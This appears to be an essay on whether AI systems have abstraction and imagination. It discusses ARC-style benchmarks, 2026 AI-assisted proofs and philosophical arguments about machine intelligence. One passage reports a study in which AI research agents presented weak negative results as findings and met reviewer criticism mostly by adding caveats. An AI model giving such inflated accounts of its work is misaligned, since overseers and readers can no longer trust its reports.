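Someone who understands a rule should be able to do more with it than answer one question. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested this in *PotARCin* with 400 public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Five models had to write each rule as a program, judge whether new examples obeyed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an answer to a possible starting grid. The three commercial models solved 84 to 89 per cent of the puzzles in the usual way. But the five models' success rates at doing all five tasks with a rule ranged from only 21 to 58 per cent, and from 1 to 8 per cent on 50 newly written puzzles.

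These drops look worse than they are, because a model that is right 85 per cent of the time on each of five unrelated questions will get all five right only 44 per cent of the time. Beger and colleagues measured this effect on 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had managed every use. At least one attempt failed in 25.5 per cent of trials when they tried five different uses once each, and in 20.2 per cent when they repeated a single use five times. Most of the failures on these puzzles therefore came from ordinary unreliability, and only a small part came from the change of use.

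The models also wrote correct programs for some rules and contradicted those programs in other answers. But each question began a new session, so the model had to find the rule again and may have found a different one. The study also lacks a formal comparison with people, and nobody knows how often people would manage all five uses.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) reports the same unreliability. It presents 1,600 newly generated puzzles on ConceptARC's 16 concepts, each with ten test grids. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent. The model did well on concepts of position, such as "center", and badly on counting and comparing objects.

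Mondorf and colleagues also compared the model's activations just after it had read each puzzle's examples. In 73 per cent of comparisons, two puzzles with the same kind of rule, such as moving objects, had activations closer to each other than to those of a puzzle with a different kind of rule, such as recolouring objects. Chance would give 50 per cent. The figure was 72 per cent when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model thus groups different puzzles by what their rules do, which is a good part of abstraction. The researchers haven't yet shown that it uses this grouping to find its answers.

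### Degree of abstraction or skill at a format

One reading of these results is that abstraction comes in degrees and machines have acquired a large part of it. Astra learned unfamiliar games with fewer actions than most people, which memorised answers can't explain if the games were really new to it. OpenAI says Astra has also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. On this reading, the shortcuts and inconsistencies show that the ability is unreliable, and they should become rarer as models improve.

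The other reading is that each test measured the narrower skill of handling a format that developers had learned to train for. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* takes this view of the earlier tests. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions to measure how much experience a model needs within a game, but Chollet's definition also includes the model's experience in training, which only the developers know.

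Such experience can make a large difference. In the study by Mondorf and colleagues, a small network trained from scratch on three examples of each puzzle got 18 per cent of the test grids right. With 24 examples of each, it got 77 per cent, more than any language model in the study. By Chollet's measure, the extra examples made the network more skilled but no more intelligent.

Scores fell to almost nothing each time a new version of ARC appeared, but this is weaker evidence for the narrower reading than it seems. The designers were looking for tasks that people could do and current models could not, so the first scores were bound to be low, whatever the models had learned.

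The evidence shows that models do more than retrieve memorised answers, and it strongly suggests that the best of them can find new rules in small, well-defined settings. It is still unclear how far that ability extends beyond such settings.

To settle this question, researchers could write tests in several formats that don't resemble grids or existing games, keep them secret, and not try them on current models while choosing the questions. They would then give the tests to a finished model and to people under the same conditions, with many new cases for each rule. If the model did about as well as people on first seeing the tests, abstraction would be a general ability that the model largely has. If it did badly, and only models trained after the formats became public did well, the narrower reading would be right.

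The closest thing to this so far is Witness, a private set of puzzle games by the researcher Guanghan Ning. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on one genre of puzzle. Witness is only one benchmark, though, and these results came before Astra.

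## What imagination is and how far machines have it

Every ARC puzzle has a rule that its designer knew before anyone tried to solve it. A solver who finds the rule learns something but adds nothing to what people already know. Many critics grant that machines can find such rules but say that machines still lack imagination.

Imagination, in its broadest sense, is the ability to represent things that are not present or not true. You use it when you picture a sofa in an empty room, when you work out whether you would have caught the train if you had left earlier, and when you think of something nobody has thought of before. A mind can have one of these abilities without the others.

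### Images, what-ifs and new ideas

In 1971 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of objects made of cubes and asked whether each pair showed the same object. The greater the angle between the two objects, the longer people took, as if they were turning a picture in their heads at a steady speed. But some people report having no mental pictures, a condition called aphantasia, and one of them, Ed Catmull, co-founded the animation company Pixar. So whether a program has anything like mental pictures is a poor guide to whether it can invent.

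Reasoning about what would have happened means changing one fact and working out what else changes with it. A chess program does this in a limited way when it examines moves it will not play. Wu and colleagues tested language models on this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), for example by asking for sums in base nine, where 27 + 62 = 100. GPT-4, an early model, was far worse at these than at ordinary sums, and much of its skill therefore depended on the usual convention. Mathematicians reason from false suppositions all the time. To prove that there is no largest prime number, for example, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. An AI system could hardly produce the long proofs of 2026 without doing the same.

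Forming new ideas is the most disputed use of imagination. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), called an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. It may be new only to the person who has it, or new in history. She described three ways of reaching one:

- Combining puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when someone first compared the heart to a pump.
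- Exploring finds something new within accepted rules, as a composer does in writing another fugue.
- Transforming changes the rules, so that people can think what made no sense before. In the nineteenth century, geometers gave up the assumption that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point outside it, and found new geometries.

Boden thought transformation was the most radical kind of creativity, but the boundary between it and exploration isn't sharp. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins pointed out that one can describe changing the rules as exploring a larger space, the space of possible rules.

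### Gopnik's argument

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, argues that language models pass on what people know and do not innovate. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) argues that human culture needs people both to copy what others have learned and to discover new things by exploring the world and testing their guesses. A model trained to predict text gets very good at copying, but nothing in that training rewards it for finding out what is true.

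In one experiment, people had to achieve a goal without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass. They could choose a ruler, which is a drawing instrument like a compass, a teapot, which has a round base to draw around, or something irrelevant. Children aged three to seven picked the useful object about 85 per cent of the time, adults about 96 per cent, and GPT-4, the best of the models, about 76 per cent. Other models did much worse. When asked only which objects go together, GPT-4 did about as well as people.

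Another set of experiments used a machine that lights up when someone puts the right blocks on it. Depending on the rule, it takes either one block or a particular pair. Young children work out the rule by playing briefly with the blocks. Language models given text descriptions of such play had trouble identifying the rule.

Even in 2023, these results weakly supported a difference in kind. GPT-4 scored only nine percentage points below the children on the tool problems, and the children saw animations while the models got text. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik allowed for change by ending their full title with "(Yet)".

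Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) developed the positive half of the view in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* by comparing the models to writing, print, libraries and markets, which let people use knowledge that others have gathered. For example, a market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, but people don't regard the market as a person with ideas. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether a language model is as intelligent as a human, because the model is a different sort of thing.

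This describes much of what people use the models for. But a library can't contain a proof that nobody has written, so original results in mathematics are a good test of the claim that models don't innovate.

### The mathematical results of 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and two equilateral triangles joined along a side give five. Mathematicians believed that the best arrangements for large numbers of points looked roughly like square grids, but in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found that this was wrong. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* treats the question as resolved and as the first fairly famous problem solved by a language model. The Fields medallist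 Tim Gowers noted, in remarks reported in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, that the model used difficult mathematics that people had produced, but he thinks no human should get credit for the solution itself.

Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, asked Claude Fable 5 about the Jacobian conjecture. This concerns rules that turn a point's coordinates into new coordinates using polynomials, which are sums of multiples of products of the variables. The rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the rule never crushes or folds space locally. The conjecture was that another polynomial rule could then always undo it. Claude found a rule in three dimensions that turns (x, y, z) into these coordinates:

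- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, so it doubles every tiny volume and flips it like a mirror. Yet it sends three different points to the same place, as anyone can check with a pencil:

| x | y | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/4 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |
| 1 | −3/2 | 13/2 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |
| −1 | 3/2 | 13/2 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |

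This rule can't be reversed, because three different points give the same result. NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) reports that Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman confirmed the counterexample. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* explains that the original two-dimensional version remains open.

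The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed, saying in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* that there are a lot of polynomials, which are hard for people to check but not for machines. Fast checking can't be the whole explanation, because three polynomials as large as Claude's have 360 coefficients between them. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10¹⁷¹ candidates. Claude must have narrowed the search a great deal, although the formula alone doesn't show how. In Boden's terms this was exploring, since the rules of the search were more than eighty years old.

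#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. It was an open problem whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth under these equations, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof that the smooth motion can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours. This cost roughly $6 million to $10 million, according to an estimate in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

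OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones. The code passed this check, and NPR found that mathematicians largely agreed the result is correct. The Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled", but it has not finished its review. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution.

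OpenAI's proof needs an outside force to push the fluid, which the prize rules allow. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, claimed the same breakdown with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that nobody can fully check that claim yet, because they have not released a numerical data file that a key step depends on.

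Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working towards a solution, partly with OpenAI's tools, before OpenAI began. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI or its agents knew their approach, but OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before publication. If they had seen it, the model would have needed much less imagination.

#### Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI released hundreds more results in October. In the most prominent, an OpenAI model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is half of another Millennium problem. On 10 November, five outside physicists said they were satisfied after checking that the Lean code states the right problem, though they do not claim to understand the full written proof. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s.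 In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. The model therefore carried out an existing plan that required an enormous amount of work. Witten expects the other half of the problem, for which he sees no such foundation, to take far longer.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the number of primes stays as close as possible to the estimate given by a certain formula. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it, and released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. No person has read the whole argument, but on 21 November the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified that both the statement and the proof are correct. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new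 results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that using checkers written in several programming languages makes it unlikely that one hidden bug has made them all accept a false proof.

Alpöge chose the approach. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which he describes joining two quite different ideas that worked together in a simpler problem, and steering Claude to a similar setting. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, including how long a certain chain of transformations had to be. Alpöge admits in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in those parts, according to *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (Hindustan Times).

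By this account, the proof began with combining. That is significant because Tao had said in March that the hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. No one can judge whether the proof also contains a transforming idea until someone understands it. Alpöge expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary.

#### What becomes of Gopnik's argument

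If "innovate" means producing something valuable that no person had produced, these systems innovate. Human mathematicians build on earlier work too, which weakens a possible defense of Gopnik, that these systems only recombine human mathematics. The number theorist Frank Calegari used the image of a library that holds every possible book, and said that Alpöge had found the volume with the proof and taken it off the shelf. The achievement would be finding the right book, because thirty symbols allow about 10¹⁴⁷ texts of just 100 characters, and a model can't pick out a proof from so many by transmitting what is on the shelves.

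Part of Gopnik's argument still holds, however. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik said that innovation requires testing guesses against something other than what people have written. Such tests are easy in mathematics because a computer can check a proof, and developers also train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers. The models may innovate in mathematics because they no longer depend on imitation alone. If so, they should do worse where answers can't be checked.

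### Research without a checker

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and full web access. The papers were unpublished, so the agent could not look up their findings. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the agent's paper on each question as they would a conference submission.

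The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In each paper, they rated originality at least as high as quality, clarity or significance, giving it 3 out of 4 in one and 2 out of 4 in the other. The agents had started with proposals much like the researchers' own.

The two agents went wrong afterwards, testing their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presenting weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers identified many of the faults that the human researchers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They left more than half of the model budget unspent.

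Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain them. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra and the systems that produced the autumn's proofs, and nobody has published results from the same test on those newer systems.

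The contrast with mathematics makes sense if we separate having ideas from judging them. Suppose a model has one good idea in every thousand attempts. With a perfect checker, 5,000 attempts give it a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. Now suppose it relies on a judge who accepts 90 per cent of good ideas but also 5 per cent of bad ones. The 5,000 attempts will contain about five good ideas, and the judge will accept four or five of them along with about 250 bad ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of the accepted ideas will be good. Boden's definition requires a creative idea to be valuable, so imagination in her sense includes judgement, which is where the agents seem to have fallen short.

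In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Laboratory tests can show that an enzyme works, but not who had the idea. To decide that, outsiders would need to see what the group told Claude and what Claude added.

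### Asking an old model for a later discovery

To be sure that nobody told a model the answer, researchers can train it only on texts from before a discovery and then ask it to make that discovery. Hassabis has proposed training a model on texts up to the early twentieth century and testing whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Researchers at the University of Zurich have built a family of models, Ranke-4B, that could be a starting point. The models were trained from scratch on historical texts, and the earliest version's texts end in 1913. The researchers built them so that historians could question a model with no information about later events, not to make discoveries. The models are also far smaller than the leading systems, so one's failure to find relativity would be very weak evidence about what a large model could do.

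The amount of text is hard to increase, because people before 1913 left much less than the modern internet contains. Later knowledge can also get into the text through a misdated scan or an editor's preface. Asking for a theory in which gravity is the curvature of space and time reveals the main idea, but asking for "something important about gravity" may get a sensible reply on another subject.

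A failure would be hard to interpret in any case, because nearly every physicist alive in 1913 also failed to find general relativity, and they didn't lack imagination. A fairer test would use dozens of discoveries of varying difficulty, repeat each trial many times, and include ideas that looked promising at the time but proved wrong. It would be impressive if the model favoured the correct ideas more often than the experts of the period did.

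Like the historical test, open problems can show whether a machine can find something its training text did not contain, such as a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. But people had already posed those problems, often in exact terms, whereas Einstein had to see that the accepted ideas of space and time were worth giving up. The historical test is therefore most useful for transforming, the kind of creativity for which the 2026 results provide the least evidence.

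### The argument from distinct faculties

Some sceptics combine the points about language, abstraction and imagination into one argument:

1. Language, abstraction and imagination are separate faculties.
2. Machines have copied some of them but not all.
3. So machines have not copied human intelligence.
4. So machines cannot expand human intelligence.

The separation is clearest for language, because some people with severe aphasia can still calculate and reason. There is similar evidence for part of imagination. In 2007 Hassabis, then a neuroscientist, and his colleagues asked five people with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus to imagine scenes such as lying on a sandy beach. Four could still talk and reason but could describe only disconnected fragments of the scenes.

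Abstraction and the forming of new ideas are much harder to separate. Someone who sees that a hospital queue and a blocked traffic lane have the same structure has both abstracted and, in Boden's sense, combined two familiar ideas. The first step is therefore true of some of these abilities and doubtful for others.

The second step depends on what counts as copying. If machines must work as people do, they may have copied none of the faculties, since they may produce even grammar differently. If matching human results is enough, they have copied language, much of abstraction, and, in mathematics, combining and exploring. They have not shown that they can judge ideas well in open-ended research. However, the economics blog Noahpinion observes that people's remaining advantages tend to disappear almost as soon as someone identifies them.

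If human intelligence means the whole set of human abilities, the third step follows from the second. But it describes the present and gives no reason to think that the missing abilities will stay missing.

The fourth step doesn't follow. A pocket calculator has no imagination, yet it greatly extended what people can do with numbers. People can also supply the faculty that a machine lacks, as Alpöge did when he chose an approach and Claude took it further than he could. And if the faculties are separate, engineers can build them separately and improve one without understanding the rest. An essay in the magazine Aeon applies this reasoning to the more ambitious goal of recreating human freedom. It divides what makes people special into wisdom, creativity and autonomy, and argues that people could recreate freedom only by analysing it into its parts.

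The sceptic's better reply is to accept this but point out that separate faculties still have to work together, which Tooby considered a hard problem in its own right, and that a missing one can hold back all the others. If a scientist spends 60 per cent of her time on calculations and 40 per cent on deciding what is worth calculating, a machine that does the calculations instantly makes her only two and a half times as fast. Any further gain depends on whether developers can also improve the deciding.

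In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. Understanding AI considers the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right if good judgement about open-ended matters is hard to test. Developers could try to teach this judgement by rewarding models for picking the past research projects that later succeeded. But a project's value can take years to become clear, and the records contain little about good ideas that nobody pursued.

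## Whether a machine can reproduce human intelligence

Whether machines have copied a human faculty depends on what counts as a copy. A sundial and a pendulum clock, for example, both tell the time but have little else in common. A quartz clock and a pendulum clock share functions as well as results, because each has one part that vibrates at a steady rate and another that counts the vibrations, although the vibrating part is a crystal in one and a swinging weight in the other. Only a second pendulum clock of the same design would also have the same inner workings as the first.

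A machine reproduces the results of human intelligence if it can do what people do, from proving theorems to calming an angry customer. It reproduces the functions if it also has parts that do the jobs of memory, attention and planning. It reproduces the workings if those parts do their jobs the way brain cells do. Reproducing the results doesn't guarantee reproducing the functions or the workings. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) points out that there are many procedures for sorting a list, and that a brain, a computer, a set of water pipes or a group of people could carry them out.

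Growth requires only that a machine produce certain results, mainly better AI designs. Good's argument would still apply if the machine did this by a method unknown in nature. Copying how the brain works might even be a poor start, since making an emulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers thinks emulations could still help, because people could run them faster or in large groups, modify them, or study them to learn how thinking works. But he uses emulation mainly to show that human-level AI is possible.

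### The argument from brain emulation

Chalmers's main argument for the equivalence premise runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine within centuries.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact lawfully, as the parts of every organ other than the brain seem to. To reject the first premise, that the brain is a machine, a critic has to hold that something outside this system, such as a non-physical mind, affects what the brain does. Chalmers is sympathetic to some non-physical views of consciousness, but he sees little evidence for one this strong. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

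The second premise rests on the assumptions that a simulation can follow microscopic physical processes to any desired accuracy, and that simulating the parts accurately enough reproduces the behaviour of the whole. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a strict version, that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. An ordinary Turing machine can't do this for quantum systems in the sense he intended, so he described a quantum computer that could. His principle is widely accepted but has not been proved.

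The premise also assumes that people will build the simulation. In his reply to critics, Chalmers guessed that by the end of this century people would be able to simulate individual cells and their connections well. He allowed a second century for whatever else matters inside the brain and a third for the body and its surroundings, but admitted that these were rough guesses.

The third premise is nearly true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, and an emulation in his sense reproduces approximate patterns of behaviour. Since the match need only be approximate, an emulated person doesn't have to say exactly what the original would have said.

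### The argument from evolution

The second argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence by mechanical processes, without a miracle.
2. If it did, people can produce human-level AI.

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. They would only have to find a process similar to evolution in the ways that matter, without repeating the history of life. Machine learning is an encouraging example because it also produces abilities through a very long series of small changes that nobody plans individually.

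The argument's weak point is that evolution may have produced human intelligence by luck. Suppose intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion. The inhabitants of that planet would look back on a history in which every step toward intelligence succeeded, just as they would if intelligence evolved nearly everywhere. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in a reply to Chalmers that people therefore can't tell from their own existence which is the case.

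Chalmers has some sympathy with the principle that a hypothesis deserves more credence the more observers it implies. Philosophers dispute this principle, which favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. Octopuses are less controversial evidence for that view, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours and humans would exist to consider the question whether or not octopuses had become intelligent. However, they show only that octopus-level intelligence evolved more than once, and the step from there to human intelligence may have required luck. Because of such doubts, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

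### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (in 1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (most fully in 1994) argued that minds aren't computers, based on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so exact that a machine could check every step of a proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved.

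He did this by coding statements about proofs as statements about numbers. For any such system he could then construct a statement of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when the system can't prove it. If the system did prove G, it could also verify that this proof existed, and so prove the opposite of G. Therefore a consistent system can't prove G, so G is true.

Lucas reasoned that a machine that produces arithmetical truths amounts to a formal system and so has its own Gödel statement, G. The machine can't prove G, but a person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that it is true. Lucas concluded that for any machine, there is something a human mind can do that the machine can't.

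The contested step is the claim that the person can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person must also know that the system is consistent. This may be easy for the tidy systems that logicians study, but a program able to match a human mathematician could have billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody could tell from them whether it would ever contradict itself. It probably would, because human mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves too. Turing had remarked as early as 1947 that such theorems set no limit on how intelligent a machine can be if it isn't expected to be infallible.

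The philosopher C. H. Whiteley used the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" to show that people have a similar problem. Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. Everyone else can see that it is true, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than Lucas.

Penrose recognised that mathematicians might be following a sound procedure without being able to know that it is sound. He found this very hard to believe, but it is roughly what one would expect of a brain that evolved for purposes other than mathematics.

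Even if Penrose were right, people might still be able to build an intelligent machine. He thinks the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and Chalmers replies that engineers could try to exploit the same processes. In answer to a related argument by the logician Selmer Bringsjord, Chalmers adds that a Turing machine may be capable of everything that mice, apes and Einstein can do. If so, a Turing machine could also be capable of intelligence far greater than Einstein's.

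### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes back other characters, which are excellent answers. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough to produce understanding.

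The best-known reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the man would then contain a second system, which understands Chinese even though he doesn't.

The story is also easier to accept if you picture a room of ordinary size. If a program needs a trillion steps of arithmetic for each word, a man doing one step a second would take about 32,000 years to produce one word. People's intuitions about what such a system would understand may be unreliable.

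Neither side disputes the machine's ability, since Searle stipulates that its answers are excellent. If the questions were about designing computer chips, an engineer could use the answers to build working chips. (Bender's argument about meaning differs here because her octopus was supposed to give bad answers.) Searle also accepted that brains are machines that think, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think too. His argument counts against the idea that matching human results, or even running the same program, is enough to have a mind, but it doesn't affect the argument for growth.

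### Skill, bodies and tacit knowledge

Hubert Dreyfus, another American philosopher, did argue about ability. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the assumption, then common in AI, that skill consists of applying rules to symbols. An experienced driver changes gear by the sound of the engine, without consulting a rule. Dreyfus thought that people notice what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs and long practice, and that a programmer who tried to write all this down as facts and rules would never finish.

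He was largely right about the programmers. Since the 1980s, the Cyc project has tried to record common sense in a form that computers can use. SciTechDaily reports that it had 25 million entries after forty years, and that Peter Denning thinks even these weren't enough to give programs the background experts have.

Chalmers replies that Dreyfus allows that the brain may be a mechanical system that works without such rules, as a neural network does, for example, and that machines can work that way too. A network can recognise faces without anyone having written rules for doing so. Dreyfus later discussed neural networks and remained doubtful, because he thought a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and had a body like theirs.

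In his 2026 essay, "Turing's Mistake", Denning applies the objection to language models. He lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that he thinks machine learning can't capture: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, practical skills, and a society's culture and history. Computers can process only what someone has encoded, and he argues that people can't encode what they can't express. A virtuoso violinist, for instance, can't tell a pupil how to produce the music.

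The pupil still learns by listening, trying, hearing the difference and trying again, so even people don't pass on this knowledge by describing it. A machine could learn in a similar way from recordings of sound and movement, without anyone having to explain the skill. A more serious question is whether enough such recordings exist. The internet contains vast amounts of text but hardly any measurements of how hard a violinist presses the bow.

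Denning adds that a robot could never grasp how the musician feels, which returns to Searle's subject. He also thinks neural networks may develop their own tacit knowledge, which people will be unable to read. Machines could then be very capable without human know-how, which is partly why Denning considers them dangerous.

### Minds as systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make the most sweeping claim, that no machine will ever have general intelligence. They are materialists and don't appeal to anything beyond physics. They argue that computers run algorithms, algorithms implement mathematical models, and people can't make adequate models of complex systems. They count a human being in a natural and social environment as a complex system, meaning one that keeps evolving, never settles into equilibrium and has no fixed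 range of possible states.

They use the concept of ergodicity to explain the difficulty. In an ergodic process, the average for one case over a long time equals the average across many cases at once. They borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to illustrate a process that lacks this property. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. If a player starts with $100, the four equally likely outcomes after two rounds are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, a gain of 5 per cent a round, but three players in four have lost money. Over many rounds, nearly every player's money approaches zero while the average across players keeps rising.

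Machine learning faces a similar problem, they argue, because a system's success in training predicts its later performance only if the future resembles the training data. Human life keeps producing situations that don't resemble it, so good scores on past data don't guarantee good performance in new situations.

The gamble can't support so strong a conclusion, because it is easy to model. A player who stakes a quarter of her money each round gains 12.5 per cent or loses 10 per cent. One win and one loss together multiply her money by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so she gets richer in the long run. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurring patterns. The argument then depends on how far human affairs lack such patterns, and people evidently find quite a few of them when planning harvests, elections and school terms.

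They have a better case against the emulation argument. Simulating a brain exactly would require the equations and starting state for about 10²⁶ particles and for the surroundings the brain interacts with, and nobody can measure that state. Chalmers can answer that an approximate emulation might need to model only cells and their connections. Neuroscientists don't yet know whether that is enough, so his second premise is a forecast that could be wrong.

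Landgrebe and Smith also object that even an exact simulation would follow only one possible course of events, so it couldn't predict an open environment. But a person follows only one course too. A weather simulation fails as a forecast if it puts a storm on the wrong day, but a simulated engineer can still design a bridge even if it differs from the one the original engineer designs.

They define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately, without preparation, to processes that nobody can model. On their materialist view, then, a physical object does this without a complete mathematical model of the world. The hardest question for them is why an artificial object would need one. They answer that a computer can only run models, but a model can be partial and still useful, as they accept in the case of grammar. Their argument does not determine how much partial models can do.

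### The intractability proof

Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range. Landgrebe and Smith point out that this doesn't mean training will find the right network. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that no training method could find one in a feasible time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to make a program that behaves like a person. They assume that human thought is a form of computation, so that such a program exists, and give her every advantage:

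- She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with what people do in them, with no errors or bias.
- She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- Her program must fit within some memory limit, but she can buy more memory.
- She doesn't have to succeed every time, and her program has to beat chance only slightly.

The last condition has an exact form. Let n be the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation. If A is the program, its success rate must satisfy

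probability that A's behaviour is appropriate ≥ (appropriate behaviours ÷ possible behaviours) + ε(n),

where the margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours suit each situation, random choice succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and at a given n a program that succeeds 5.1 per cent of the time could be good enough.

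Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the size of the input. If n is 100, a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes a method that takes n³ steps in a thousandth of a second. The same computer would need about 40 trillion years for a method that takes 2ⁿ steps.

The proof connects Ingenia's task to an abstract puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver sees strings of binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, given assumptions about computation that most experts believe but nobody has proved. The proof then goes as follows:

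1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program it produces on new strings. Out of 10,000, coin-tossing would get about 5,000 right, give or take a hundred.
4. Repeat this several times and keep the best program. If it clearly beats chance, the labels are predictable. If it doesn't, they almost certainly aren't.
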